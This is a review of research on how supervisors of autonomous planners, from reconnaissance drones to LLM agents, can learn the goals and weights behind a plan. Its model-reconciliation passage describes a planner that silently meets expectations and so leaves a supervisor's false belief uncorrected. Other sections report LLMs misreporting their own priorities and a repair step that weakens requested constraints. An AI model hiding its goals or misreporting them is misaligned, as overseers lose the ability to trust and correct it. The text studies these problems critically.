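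Forty-five minutes into the flight, the supervisor has received no messages, but she knows roughly where the aircraft is, why it is going there and what it will do next, which covers all three levels of the SAT model. If the aircraft then reports a target at 1:40, she can predict that it will stay after the two-hour mark. Because she already knows the rule, she can learn as much from a report that takes a second to read as from a much longer one.

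The same approach suits a planner's weights. In a briefing the day before a mission, the supervisor would have time to ask why the planner preferred route A and learn that it gave exposure no weight. If the planner had priority controls, she would also have time to change that. A debriefing would come too late to save a mission that had gone wrong, but it could reveal, in time for the next flight, a goal that nobody had thought to mention.

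The best evidence for displaced transparency comes from studies of debriefing in human teams. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined results from 46 samples, totaling 2,136 people, and found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% on average compared with control groups. Unlike a planner, human teammates can question each other and notice when someone looks puzzled, so the benefit might be smaller with software. Miller had not yet tested displaced transparency with automated systems when he proposed it.

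The experiment with MD-11 pilots suggests that preparation alone is not enough. Pilots who had studied the possible descents the night before still often failed to recognise a late descent from the conventional label.

### When the goal changes after the briefing

A briefing can prepare the supervisor for a change of goal if the change follows an agreed rule and she can tell when the rule applies. The decision at the two-hour mark meets both conditions, provided that she hears about any target. A search planner that switches from maximising detection to minimising travel once it has covered 80% of the area meets only the first. Even if she remembers the rule, she can't tell which goal is active unless the display shows her the coverage during the flight or announces the switch.

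A change outside the agreed rules is worse, because the briefing then gives the supervisor false confidence. If a fuel leak made the planner abandon the search at 1:20, a supervisor who had attended the briefing would think the aircraft was still searching, whereas one who had never seen the plan would know that she didn't know what it was doing. Miller accepts that events can make a plan obsolete and that the supervisor won't know this has happened without communication. He argues that the shared plan still helps once a message gets through, because "fuel leak" would be enough for her to work out that the aircraft could no longer monitor a target.

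Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues revised the SAT model partly to deal with such changes. The agent reported its goals, reasons and forecasts as three separate items in the original model, but in the revised version a change in any of them can alter the others. For example, a robot makes a new plan if it is unlikely to achieve the result it forecast, and it may adopt a different goal if its understanding of its constraints changes. People also tell the agent their own goals and reasoning in the revised model, so that it can take them into account.

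This suggests using the briefing to cover the goals, the weights and the rules for changing them. During the mission, the screen would always show the current goal and interrupt the supervisor only when that goal changed, with a message such as "Now minimising travel. Was: finding targets. Reason: fuel leak." She would have far less to read than with a continuous report at all three levels.

If the planner reports only changes to its goal, the supervisor can't tell whether silence means that the goal is the same or that a message didn't arrive. Occasional confirmations would help while the radio link works. For times when the link fails, Chen and colleagues describe a map, based on a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell, that marks where contact ended, where the vehicle was heading and where its instructions will send it without contact. A display could present goals in the same way, for example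 "Goal at last contact: find targets. After 10 minutes without contact: return by the shortest route." The supervisor would then know that the aircraft might fly straight through enemy sensor range on its way home, and she could change that instruction before take-off.

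## Explanations and movements that reveal why a plan was chosen

A standing report of the planner's goals can't cover everything, so a supervisor who notices something odd may want to ask about it. Hastie, Robb and colleagues (2019) give an example from MIRIAM, a conversational assistant for people who supervise remote vehicles. An operator notices an underwater vehicle spiralling upwards, asks why, and is told "to do a GPS fix". The spiral could easily look like a fault, and the operator had probably not been thinking about the goal behind it.

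The operator might still wonder why the vehicle had to surface at that moment instead of finishing its work first. One question that explainable planning tries to answer is why the system did not do something else (Chakraborti, Fadnis and colleagues, 2017, *Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent*). An answer to that question is called a contrastive explanation.

### Asking for route B

To answer "Why route A and not route B?", a planner can go through four steps:

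1. The supervisor names the alternative, either by drawing it or by adding a constraint such as "stay out of enemy sensor range".
2. The planner finds the best plan that meets the constraint, using its usual formula.
3. It measures the same quantities for both plans.
4. It reports what changes, and how many points each change is worth.

| | Route A | Route B | Effect on the score of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
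| Targets photographed | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fuel burned | 60% | 80% | **−2** |
| Time in enemy sensor range | 10 minutes | 0 minutes | **0 (not counted)** |
| Score by the planner's formula | 44 | 42 | −2 |

The supervisor can read the planner's priorities from the last column. Using an extra 20 percentage points of fuel lowers the score by 2 points, while avoiding 10 minutes of exposure doesn't change it. As with a standing report, designers have to make the planner include quantities that it can measure but doesn't score. Otherwise, the exposure row would be missing.

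She can also ask about a limit instead of a particular route. If she asked for at most 6 minutes in sensor range, the planner would return the compromise route C, which it would not choose under any setting of the weights. Route C burns 72% of the fuel, so she would learn that cutting exposure by 4 minutes takes another 12 percentage points of fuel.

### Trade-offs that the planner finds by itself

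Contrastive questions are hard to ask if the supervisor has no alternative in mind. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020) made the planner look for alternatives itself. For each objective, it searches for a plan that does better on that objective by a chosen margin while doing as well as possible on the others. If it finds one, it fills in a template that states what would improve, what would get worse, and that the improvement is not worth the loss. If it finds none, it reports that too.

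The margin affects which alternative the supervisor sees. Suppose exposure were one of the planner's objectives, with a weight too small to change its choice of route A. The search would return route C with a margin of 1 minute and route B with a margin of 5 minutes. Sukkerd and colleagues warn that a very small margin can produce an alternative too similar to the original plan for anyone to learn much from it, but they leave the choice of margin open.

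Explanations also need units that people understand. In one example, a robot delivers packages inside a building and tries to limit its travel time, its collisions and its intrusions on the occupants. Minutes and collisions make sense to anyone, but a total of "intrusiveness points" doesn't, so the explanation counts places instead, as in "somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

Of the 106 people recruited online to test the method, 99 provided valid data. Each participant received a set of priorities in dollars, such as $1 per second of travel, and judged whether the robot's proposed route was the best available by those priorities. In half the scenarios, the robot had planned with different priorities. Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The 50 people in the explanation group also saw one to three alternatives, with the robot's reasons for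 rejecting them.

The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, which overstates it. For a typical participant and question, the fitted model implies these chances of a correct answer:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Robot shared the participant's priorities | 68% | 89% |
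| Robot had different priorities | 44% | 75% |

Without explanations, people did slightly worse than chance when the robot's priorities differed from theirs. They were about as confident as when the priorities matched, so they had no warning that they were likely to be wrong.

The improvement is large, but it may not come from participants understanding the robot's priorities. Those in the explanation group could use a calculator to apply their own dollar amounts to an alternative and see whether it was cheaper. The others had to find a better route on the map by themselves. A list of alternatives without reasons might have worked just as well, but no group received one.

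The method also can't reveal that the planner gives no weight to secrecy. It considers only objectives with a weight above zero, so the planner never searches for a route that reduces exposure. A designer who thought of exposure could fix this by giving it a tiny weight.

### Goals that no plan can satisfy together

When a supervisor asks "Why not?", the answer is sometimes that no plan can achieve all the goals they set. Goal-conflict analysis looks for the smallest sets of goals that no plan can satisfy together. Dropping any one goal from such a set makes it possible to achieve the rest together.

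Suppose the supervisor wants to photograph all five targets, stay out of sensor range and land with at least 30% of the fuel. The planner has routes A and B and a shorter route that skips one target.

| | Five photographs | No time in sensor range | At least 30% of fuel left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | Yes | No | Yes (40%) |
| Route B | Yes | Yes | No (20%) |
| Shorter route | No (4) | Yes | Yes (35%) |

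If these are the only routes, the planner can meet any two of the goals but not all three. When the supervisor asks why route A enters sensor range, the planner can answer that staying out would mean giving up either the fifth photograph or the fuel reserve. If she had also asked for a landing before dark, and all three routes allowed it, the planner would leave that goal out of its answer because it isn't part of the conflict.

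MAPGEN, the Mars rover planner, also computed minimal conflicts, but they could contain hundreds of its internal constraints. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) tested a version that finds conflicts only between properties a user might care about and states them in everyday language. One of its answers is that you can't do all three of the following: take your friend to the sports centre, your child to the music school and your grandmother to the supermarket.

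The software can also answer that there is no conflict. If the supervisor dropped the fuel reserve and asked again why route A enters sensor range, it would tell her that the aircraft can avoid the sensors and still take all five photographs. This answer might surprise her more than a conflict would. It shows that the planner could have kept the aircraft hidden, but she would still need the comparison with route B to see that it chose route A to save fuel.

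Eifler and colleagues ran their test on three problems: delivering packages, organising a family's afternoon and collecting data with a Mars rover. For each problem, 50 people could ask why a plan left a property out and 50 could not. Participants earned a bonus for satisfying the more valuable properties.

| | Conflicts in the problem | Did the explanations improve the plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Family's afternoon | 25 | Yes, throughout the 30 minutes |
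| Package delivery | 37 | Yes, from about 15 minutes onwards |
| Mars rover | 102 | No significant difference |

People who had already used the tool on another problem seemed to get more from the explanations in the rover problem, but that difference was mostly not significant either. The 102 conflicts may have been too many to explore in half an hour.

The comparison probably makes the explanations look more effective than they were. The researchers removed people from the explanation group if they never asked a question, and a footnote gives a dropout rate of 25% among first-time users. Some of the people removed were presumably less interested in the task. The other group had no questions to ask, so equally uninterested people could stay in it if they made a reasonable attempt.

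### Putting the questions in ordinary words

The tool offered fixed questions and answered them with lists. *Conversational Goal-Conflict Explanations in Planning via Multi-Agent LLMs* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2025) proposed putting a language model between the person and the planner. The model translates the person's question into a form the planner can process. The planner's own algorithms then compute the conflicts, and the model turns the result into a reply. The person can ask a follow-up such as "Can you enforce it?" without repeating which goal "it" refers to.

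The division of labour matters because it keeps the language model from determining what is possible, though the model can still misreport what the planner found. *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* warns that language models used as explainers tend to hallucinate, oversimplify and avoid conflict. Avoiding conflict would be especially unhelpful in software meant to tell people that they can't achieve all their goals.

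*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 131 people had 15 minutes to find the most valuable combination of goals in a harder version of the family's afternoon, with 19 goals and 224 conflicts. Sixty-six participants used the conversational interface, and the other 65 chose from fixed questions with template answers.

| | Conversation | Fixed questions |
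|---|---|---|
| Average best score (maximum 27) | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Reached the maximum | 15.2% | 13.8% |
| Questions asked per person | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores was not significant, but people in the conversation group found the explanations significantly more helpful. They also got more out of each question. One question in ordinary words, such as whether any more goals would fit, could trigger a separate check for every remaining goal. Their 11.4 questions produced about 42 such checks.

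In the conversation group, people who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of about 0.33). The other group showed no such pattern. Fouilhé and colleagues take this as a sign that people benefit more from the interface when they use it a lot. It could also mean that people who were doing well, or trying harder, asked more questions.

They checked 100 questions by hand and found that the software had translated 91 correctly. Most of the mistakes led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to a reply that skipped the planner's calculation. They did not measure whether the replies summarised the conflicts accurately. That gap is more worrying for a supervisor than the translation mistakes, because she would notice a pointless request for clarification but might not notice that a summary had left out a conflict.

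### Correcting the supervisor's picture of the planner

A planner could also try to work out what the supervisor has misunderstood. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) distinguishes the planner's model of a task from the model a person believes it uses. Each model includes the goals, the starting situation, and the effects and cost of every action. A plan puzzles the person when it is best by the planner's model but not by hers. Model reconciliation finds the smallest set of corrections to her model that makes the plan best by that model too.

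Suppose the supervisor believes that the planner deducts 0.5 point for every minute of exposure and always keeps 20% of the fuel in reserve. In fact, it deducts nothing for exposure and keeps only 10%. By her model, route B should beat route A by 42 points to 39. Correcting the exposure weight makes route A the winner, by 44 to 42. Correcting the reserve would make no difference, because both routes leave at least 20% of the fuel. The explanation would therefore correct only the exposure weight: "The planner deducts 0 points per minute of exposure, not 0.5."

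This is the most direct account of the hidden goal so far, and the supervisor got it without having to mention exposure. The smallest explanation is quick to read because it covers only the plan in front of her, so she would still be wrong about the fuel reserve. If the planner used 85% of the fuel on the next flight, she would be surprised again.

The method also requires information about what the supervisor believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the planner has the supervisor's model and that she can reason about it as well as the planner can. In practice, if designers had known that supervisors expected a penalty for exposure, they would probably have added one.

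If the planner does know what she expects, it has another option, which is to do what she expects and explain nothing. The paper combines the two by choosing the plan and explanation that minimise

$$\text{number of corrections} + \alpha \times \text{extra cost of the plan}$$

where the extra cost is how much worse the plan is than the planner's favourite. Route A needs one correction and has no extra cost, so its total is 1. Route B needs no correction but is 2 points worse by the planner's formula, so its total is $2\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is below 0.5, the planner flies route B in silence. Above 0.5, it flies route A and explains.

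The paper gives practical reasons for a robot to behave as people expect. A robot in a collapsed building or a rover on Mars may have too little bandwidth to send explanations. A robot with new software could behave as before for a while and reveal the changes gradually, to avoid alarming the person working with it.

But a planner that does this also hides its goals. With a low $\alpha$, the supervisor gets the route she wanted and keeps her false belief that the planner penalises exposure. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, she will discover her mistake only when meeting her expectations would lose the planner more than 2.5 points. By then she may be relying on the planner to avoid exposure.

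### Movements that give the goal away

People also infer goals from behaviour alone, such as when they see a driver drift towards an exit. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) separates three properties that researchers had often confused. A plan is explicable if it roughly matches what the observer expects, given a goal she already knows. It is predictable if she can tell what the rest of it will be. It is legible if she can tell which of several possible goals it serves. A plan to fly an aircraft straight at a target is explicable, but it isn't legible if a second target lies further along the same line.

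To plan legible behaviour, a planner has to estimate what an observer would conclude. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, treat this as Bayesian inference, in which each new observation updates the probability of each goal:

1. Give each goal that the observer considers possible a starting probability.
2. For each goal, find the cost of the best plan from the start, and the cost of the best plan that includes the movements seen so far.
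3. Divide the first cost by the second. A ratio of 1 means that the movements are an efficient way to pursue that goal, and a lower ratio means that they waste effort.
4. Raise the probability of goals with high ratios and lower the others, so that the total stays at 1.

In symbols, with $R_g$ for the ratio of goal $g$:

$$P(g \mid \text{movements}) \;\propto\; P(g)\, e^{R_g/\tau}$$

The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. When it is small, even a slight detour counts heavily against a goal.

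Imagine a drone that is 10 minutes from both a bridge and a harbour. The observer thinks each is equally likely to be its target, and $\tau$ is 0.1.

| First leg | Total time if the target is the bridge | Total time if the target is the harbour | Probability of the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two | 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| Swings out towards the bridge | 11 minutes | 15 minutes | **92%** |

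Swinging out makes the target much clearer but adds a minute to the flight. The 92% also depends heavily on $\tau$. An observer with a $\tau$ of 1, who expects detours anyway, would put the probability at 56%.

The planner in the preprint generates up to 200 plans for its real goal. For each plan, it estimates how clear the goal would be after every step, averages those estimates, and subtracts a penalty for length. It then chooses the plan with the highest score.

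Persiani and Hellström illustrate the method with a rescue. A scout robot searches for people in a building that may be full of toxic gas, while a commander outside follows it on a map. The robot announces its destination, then tries to move in a way that keeps making that destination clear to the commander. It assumes that the commander considers every room a possible destination and doesn't know about the obstacles its sensors have found. The legible path stays away from the other rooms for as long as possible, but it is less efficient because it crosses some of the obstacles.

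The commander's map shows open floor, so she would see that the robot was easy to follow but not how much harder its job had become. In effect, the planner has another pre-programmed goal, to be understood, which she would also need to know about. The penalty for length determines how much efficiency the planner gives up for that goal.

In tests on nine standard planning problems, the efficiency lost by choosing the most legible plan over the most efficient one varied widely. This comparison applies when the observer sees every action.

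| | Legibility | Length of plan |
|---|---|---|
| Campus, no penalty for length | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Logistics, no penalty | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
| Logistics, small penalty | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| Stacking blocks, no penalty | 2.4 times | 6.2 times |
| Stacking blocks, small penalty | 1.2 times | 2.5 times |

In logistics and block stacking, part of the extra length came from loops of actions, which raised the legibility score without helping the task. A person watching a robot repeat itself might well think it was broken. The tests used a simulated observer, so they can't show what a person would have thought. The evidence is better for simple movements. Persiani and Hellström cite experiments by Dragan and others in which people worked more smoothly with a robot arm when its movements were legible, and preferred those movements to the most efficient ones.

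On a reconnaissance mission the enemy may be watching too, and a drone that swings out towards the bridge shows both sides where it is going. Kulkarni and colleagues have worked on plans that are clear to friendly observers and misleading to hostile ones. Such plans work only if the two groups see different things.

### Choosing a situation that shows the weights

Legible movement usually shows where a vehicle is going, but the supervisor of route A already knew that. She needed to know how the planner weighs fuel against exposure. Huang and colleagues have worked on this version of the problem with a robot that, according to Sukkerd and colleagues, communicates its objective function by selecting scenarios that bring out its most informative behaviour.

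The routes from earlier examples show why the choice of scenario matters. Suppose the supervisor knows the fuel weight and thinks the exposure weight could be 0, 0.1 or 0.5.

| The supervisor sees the planner choose | Exposure weights that remain possible |
|---|---|
| Route A over route B | 0 or 0.1 |
| Route D over route E | 0 |

Route D saves a little fuel but is much more exposed, and even a weight of 0.1 on exposure would have ruled it out. A short demonstration in the pre-mission briefing could therefore replace a lot of flying, if the supervisor noticed the exposure, drew the right conclusion from it, and believed that the planner always picks the route with the best score.

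### Questions nobody thinks to ask

A supervisor who suspects that the planner ignores secrecy can confirm it with one well-chosen question. But if she doesn't suspect this, she might reasonably ask why the aircraft doesn't fly route A in the opposite direction. If the reverse route burns 63% of the fuel and, like route A, spends 10 minutes in sensor range, the planner will correctly answer that the reverse route is 0.3 point worse on fuel. Because the two routes have the same exposure, the answer won't mention it, and she will learn nothing about how the planner treats secrecy.

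People seem to find it hard to ask questions of any kind. In a pilot for the 2026 study, non-expert users often struggled to think of questions, and those they asked covered a narrow range. Fouilhé and colleagues then had the language model suggest up to three questions at each step. In the main study, participants picked about 62% of their questions from these suggestions. They asked whether they could add a goal far more often than they asked why something was impossible, probably because the software kept suggesting the question about adding a goal.

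Suggestions help with the wording, but the software in that study based them on goals already on its list. The researchers had also switched off the feature for adding new goals so that everyone would solve the same problem. Eifler and colleagues fixed the list too, and Sukkerd and colleagues told participants all three things that the robot was trying to limit. These were sensible ways to run a fair experiment, but they meant that no participant in any of the three studies had the chance to discover a goal that was missing from the planner's list or that nobody had mentioned to them.

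Legible behaviour doesn't depend on the supervisor asking questions, but it has a similar limit. In the formula above, if a goal's starting probability is zero, it stays at zero whatever the aircraft does. If it never occurs to the supervisor that the planner would accept any amount of exposure to save fuel, she will explain the aircraft's path some other way, perhaps by assuming it has found a new target near the sensors.

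One remedy is to show several plans before anyone asks. Chakraborti and colleagues, whose software helped groups make decisions in an IBM meeting room, displayed a few of the best plans side by side. They suggest this can bring out preferences users never specified. A supervisor who saw routes A, B and C, with fuel and exposure listed for each, might well realise that she cared about exposure. But if the planner picked the three highest-scoring plans, they could all be slight variations on route A. To avoid this, it would have to pick plans that differ in ways its scoring formula ignores.

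Alternatively, the planner could check the quantities it measures but doesn't score, without waiting for the supervisor to ask about them. Each time it proposed a plan, it would run the same kind of search on these quantities that Sukkerd and colleagues used for a planner's objectives. For route A, the result might read: "Exposure is not counted. It could fall from 10 minutes to 0 for 20 percentage points more fuel." With thirty unscored quantities, a supervisor in a hurry would skip the list, so the designers would have to decide how the planner selects which results to show.

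## Planners whose goals are learned or written in prompts

Someone must be able to list the quantities a planner measures but doesn't score before the planner can check them. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, can write a mission plan without calculating a score. If told to photograph five targets and bring the vehicle back, it might keep the vehicle away from enemy sensors, because people who write about reconnaissance usually want to stay hidden. Or it might propose route A. In either case, the supervisor has no exposure weight to look up.

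Reinforcement learning leaves a similar gap. Designers use a reward formula to train a policy, a function that picks an action in each situation. They could show the supervisor that formula, but the finished policy doesn't use it to choose actions. If the routes that saved fuel during training also avoided sensors, she couldn't tell from the formula whether the policy would save fuel or avoid sensors when it couldn't do both.

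### Where the goals come from

Goals can reach a language-model planner from several places.

| Source | Example | Kind of goal | Can the supervisor read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's request | "Photograph these five targets" | Explicit | Yes |
| The system prompt, standing instructions from the developers | "Prefer short routes" | Pre-programmed | If the developers show it |
| Training | A tendency to choose cautious routes | Pre-programmed, though perhaps nobody intended it | No |
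| Scoring tools and automatic checks | Rejecting routes that leave too little fuel | Pre-programmed | If the developers show them |

The supervisor's implicit goals have no row because she hasn't given them to the planner. The model may still infer some of them, which a conventional planner can't do, but she can't easily tell which ones.

*SHRIMP* (Schroder, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that controls a pair of robot arms and takes its goals from most of these sources. The user types a request, and the language model GPT 5.1 turns it into steps. In the prompt, the developers tell the model to favour high-level steps, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere, over the small movements that make them up. Automatic checks then alter the plan, for example by raising an arm's path to clear an obstacle. Someone who wondered why the arm rose so high might find no explanation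 in the request.

A supervisor who had read the prompt and the checks still wouldn't know how the model weighs one goal against another. If she asked it to hurry and the system prompt said to avoid risk, there would be no number for how much risk to accept to save a minute.

### Two drives on Mars

NASA has used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to plan routes for its Perseverance rover. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, following waypoints that Claude generated. Human drivers normally place these waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart.

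According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory first gave Claude data and lessons from their years of driving the rover. Claude analysed images taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own draft and revised it. The engineers ran the commands through a simulated rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. They also reviewed the route and made minor changes.

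Neither organisation reports who chose the destinations or what the engineers told Claude about trading a shorter drive for a safer one. The mission team probably chose the destinations, since NASA describes the model's job as creating waypoints. The simulation could predict the rover's position and the hazards it would meet, but not whether the scientists would have preferred a different safe route.

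Anthropic describes one correction to Claude's route. The drivers divided part of it more finely because ground-level images, which Claude hadn't seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly. The problem came from missing data, so a list of Claude's goals would not have revealed it.

Anthropic also reports that the engineers estimate this method will halve route-planning time, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in that figure. The faster method might also make risks easier to miss. In the flight-planning experiment by Layton and colleagues, pilots who drew their own routes noticed risks that others missed when reviewing a finished route.

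*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) turns a single instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones, so far in simulation. Its developers plan to compare it with manual waypoint planning on measures that include how well people detect errors.

### Seeing and editing a robot's steps

Schroder and colleagues tested whether people find a language-model planner more transparent when they can see its steps. Thirty-five people each planned one kitchen task, such as setting a table, with three versions of the interface. They could watch a simulation of the plan before running it on the real robot arms.

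| | No plan shown | High-level steps shown | All steps shown and editable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of plan revisions | 3.7 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| Average number of simulations | 4.7 | 4.3 | 7.6 |

Participants rated the full version 4.77 out of 7 for transparency, compared with 4.34 when they saw no plan (p = 0.026). They also felt more in control with the full version. Ratings for the version with only high-level steps did not differ significantly from either of the other two.

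Schroder and colleagues conclude that people need to interact with the plan as well as see it. The results don't quite establish this, because the full version was not significantly better than the one with only high-level steps. The full version also showed finer detail, so even a clear advantage might not have come from the editing.

The full version felt like more work than the one with high-level steps (task load of 37.9 versus 29.9), but the difference was significant only for the easiest task, clearing the table. Task success and rated usability did not differ significantly between the versions.

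One of the six statements in the transparency questionnaire was about being confused by the robot's "general objectives", but participants didn't have to say what those objectives were. They learned something about how the planner had interpreted their requests, and some used the steps to work out how to reword those requests. But a movement step listed an arm, a position and an object but no purpose, so a participant who saw the arm rise would still have had to guess why.

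Six participants complained that similar requests produced different plans. This inconsistency makes it harder to infer a planner's goals from its behaviour. If the planner uses a fixed formula, one choice of route D over route E can rule out an exposure weight of 0.1, but a language model that chose route D once might choose route E the next time.

### Making changes of plan visible

*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface for software agents that do office work by clicking and typing on a screen. These agents often change their plans without telling the user. Plover presents a revised plan as a proposal, marks the changes and keeps the completed steps as they were. A timeline shows the earlier versions and what caused each revision.

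It also has a "Derived Constraints" panel, which summarises what the agent has inferred about the user's intent. In a mission planner, such a panel might read "Stay out of sensor range (assumed)". The supervisor could confirm or delete that guess. If the line were missing, she might realise she had never mentioned secrecy.

Six people tried an early prototype of Plover, and their difficulties shaped the design. In the main evaluation, which was not a user study, the researchers ran 38 tasks without human help, and 26 did not fully succeed. The paper's first author then repeated those 26 with Plover's correction tools, intervening about twice per task. This time, 17 of the 26 succeeded completely and another six improved.

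An expert who had helped design the system was likely to do better with it than an ordinary user, and the researchers present the result as an upper bound. Some of the improvement may also have been luck. All 38 tasks were ones another agent had failed, yet 12 succeeded in Plover without help, so a few of the remaining 26 might have succeeded on a second try.

Venkatesan and colleagues warn that a visible plan may make people too ready to accept an agent's progress. They did not test whether the panel helped people understand the agent's assumptions. The two evaluations therefore provide some evidence that people can follow and correct a planner's steps, but almost none that they learn its goals.

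### Asking the model for its priorities

A supervisor could also ask the model how much weight it gives to fuel and secrecy. The model would probably give a clear answer, but that answer might not describe how the model chose the route.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, measured how far such answers can be trusted. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, but not on the weights. They then used the models' new choices to estimate the weights the models were applying, and separately asked the models to report those weights.

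The reports were informative but far from exact. GPT-4o's reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 with the weights behind its choices and accounted for about 29% of the variation. Before the training, its reports had almost no relation to those weights, so it wasn't relying on common sense about flats. Extra training on accurate reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with open models and compared different stages of training.

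| | Match between choices and trained weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B, early in training | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 32B, later in training | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The early version of Qwen3 32B had learned to choose well but described its priorities poorly. Two smaller models also chose well, but the priorities they reported correlated negatively with their choices. A supervisor who trusted one of these smaller models' descriptions of its goals because it had made a hundred good choices would have been misled.

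Atkinson and colleagues could partly distinguish models that reported accurately from those that didn't by checking whether the same parts of the network drove both the choices and the reports. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 for accurate models and 0.08 for inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. This test requires access to the model's internals, so a developer could run it before deployment, but a supervisor couldn't during a mission.

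She could instead estimate the weights from the model's choices, as the researchers did. Their method, logistic regression, finds the weights that make the observed choices most likely. Route A saves 20 percentage points of fuel compared with route B and adds 10 minutes of exposure, so with a fuel weight of $f$ and an exposure weight of $w$,

$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20f - 10w)}}$$

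For route D over route E, the expression in brackets is $10f - 15w$. Suppose the model chooses A over B in nine runs out of ten, and D over E in seven out of ten. The best fit is then $f \approx 0.122$ and $w \approx 0.025$, so the model's choices imply that a minute of exposure is worth about 0.2 percentage points of fuel, while the supervisor would value it at 5 percentage points.

Ten runs per pair are far too few, though. If the model had chosen D once more, the estimated exposure weight would have been negative, implying a preference for being seen. The method also assumes that the model behaves as though it had fixed weights, and it can find weights only for the quantities the tester varied.

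*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents software that infers a person's preferences from their choices and describes them in words that the person can edit. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, the edits made the software's predictions more accurate. A mission planner could use this method to show the supervisor which priorities it had inferred from the plans she approved.

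### Turning a request into a formal goal

In a hybrid design, the language model translates the request into a formal goal, and conventional optimisation software, called a solver, makes the plan. A person can then inspect the goal before the solver uses it. Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitTAMP*, built such a planner for a spacecraft that inspects another one in orbit:

1. The language model fills in a form with the operator's priorities, limits and any manoeuvres, timings or positions mentioned in the command. It leaves the other manoeuvre details blank.
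2. Priorities and limits that the operator didn't mention get default values.
3. Planning software lists the possible sequences of manoeuvres and ranks them by the order of priorities, which covers fuel, flight time, opportunities to observe the target and safety margin.
4. A solver calculates the trajectory that uses the least fuel within the limits.

The form makes most of the goals readable, but the defaults and the fuel goal in the last step are still pre-programmed. An operator who puts safety margin first gets the sequence with the best predicted margin. The solver may then reduce that margin to save fuel, as long as the spacecraft stays within its safety limits.

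The ranking also depends on which differences the software treats as too small to matter. When two plans are that close on one priority, it treats them as equal and compares them on the next. Suppose it ranked the reconnaissance routes this way, with exposure first and fuel second. If it grouped exposure into bands of 7 minutes, routes B and C would tie, and C would win because it burns less fuel. With bands of 5 minutes, B would win on exposure alone. The operator would therefore need to see the width of the bands as well as the order of priorities.

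In simulated tests with 300 commands, the best language models filled in the form exactly right 98% of the time. A much smaller model did so 75% of the time, or 88% when it could revise its answers after feedback from a checking program. Takubo and colleagues generated the commands from completed forms using templates, so each command had one correct translation, but real operators' commands are likely to be vaguer.

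*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (2026) describes another hybrid, which has flown real drones. It turns instructions into logical formulas that specify what must be true and when. If no route can satisfy the formulas, a language model helps repair them until one can. A repair could weaken something the supervisor asked for, so it ought to require her approval. With conversational goal-conflict explanations, by contrast, the person decides which goal to give up.

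Developers can also have a conventional planner make the plan and a language model explain it, as in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (2026). The explanation may be wrong, but developers can check it against the planner's objectives, which they can't do when the language model makes the plan.

### When the solver solves the wrong problem

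A translation mistake can be harder to notice than a bad plan because the solver may work perfectly. *SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, where the program fails to run or the solver finds no solution, from semantic errors, where the program runs but has the wrong objective or constraints. If the model left out the instruction to stay out of sensor range, the solver would correctly report that route A was optimal. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) found in its audit of language-model programs that the solver gives no sign when a constraint is missing.

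These errors are common in general tests of optimisation, which mostly don't involve vehicles. In *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026), five specially trained models produced 458 programs that the solver marked as optimal, but 166 of them (36%) gave the wrong value for the objective. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a test of DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems that combined several requirements, in which the solver found a solution for 91.1% of the model's programs but only 0.5% formulated the problem correctly.

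The survey also describes checking for missing constraints by changing a limit and seeing whether the objective value changes. Suppose the supervisor allowed 10 minutes of exposure and the planner proposed route A, with a score of 44. Tightening the limit to 5 minutes should force it to choose route B, with a score of 42. If the score stayed at 44, the program probably left out the limit. The test wouldn't work if she tightened the limit from 30 minutes to 20, because route A meets both limits. In work the survey cites, this kind of check raised one Claude model's share of correct answers from 22.6% to 31.1%, so most errors remained.

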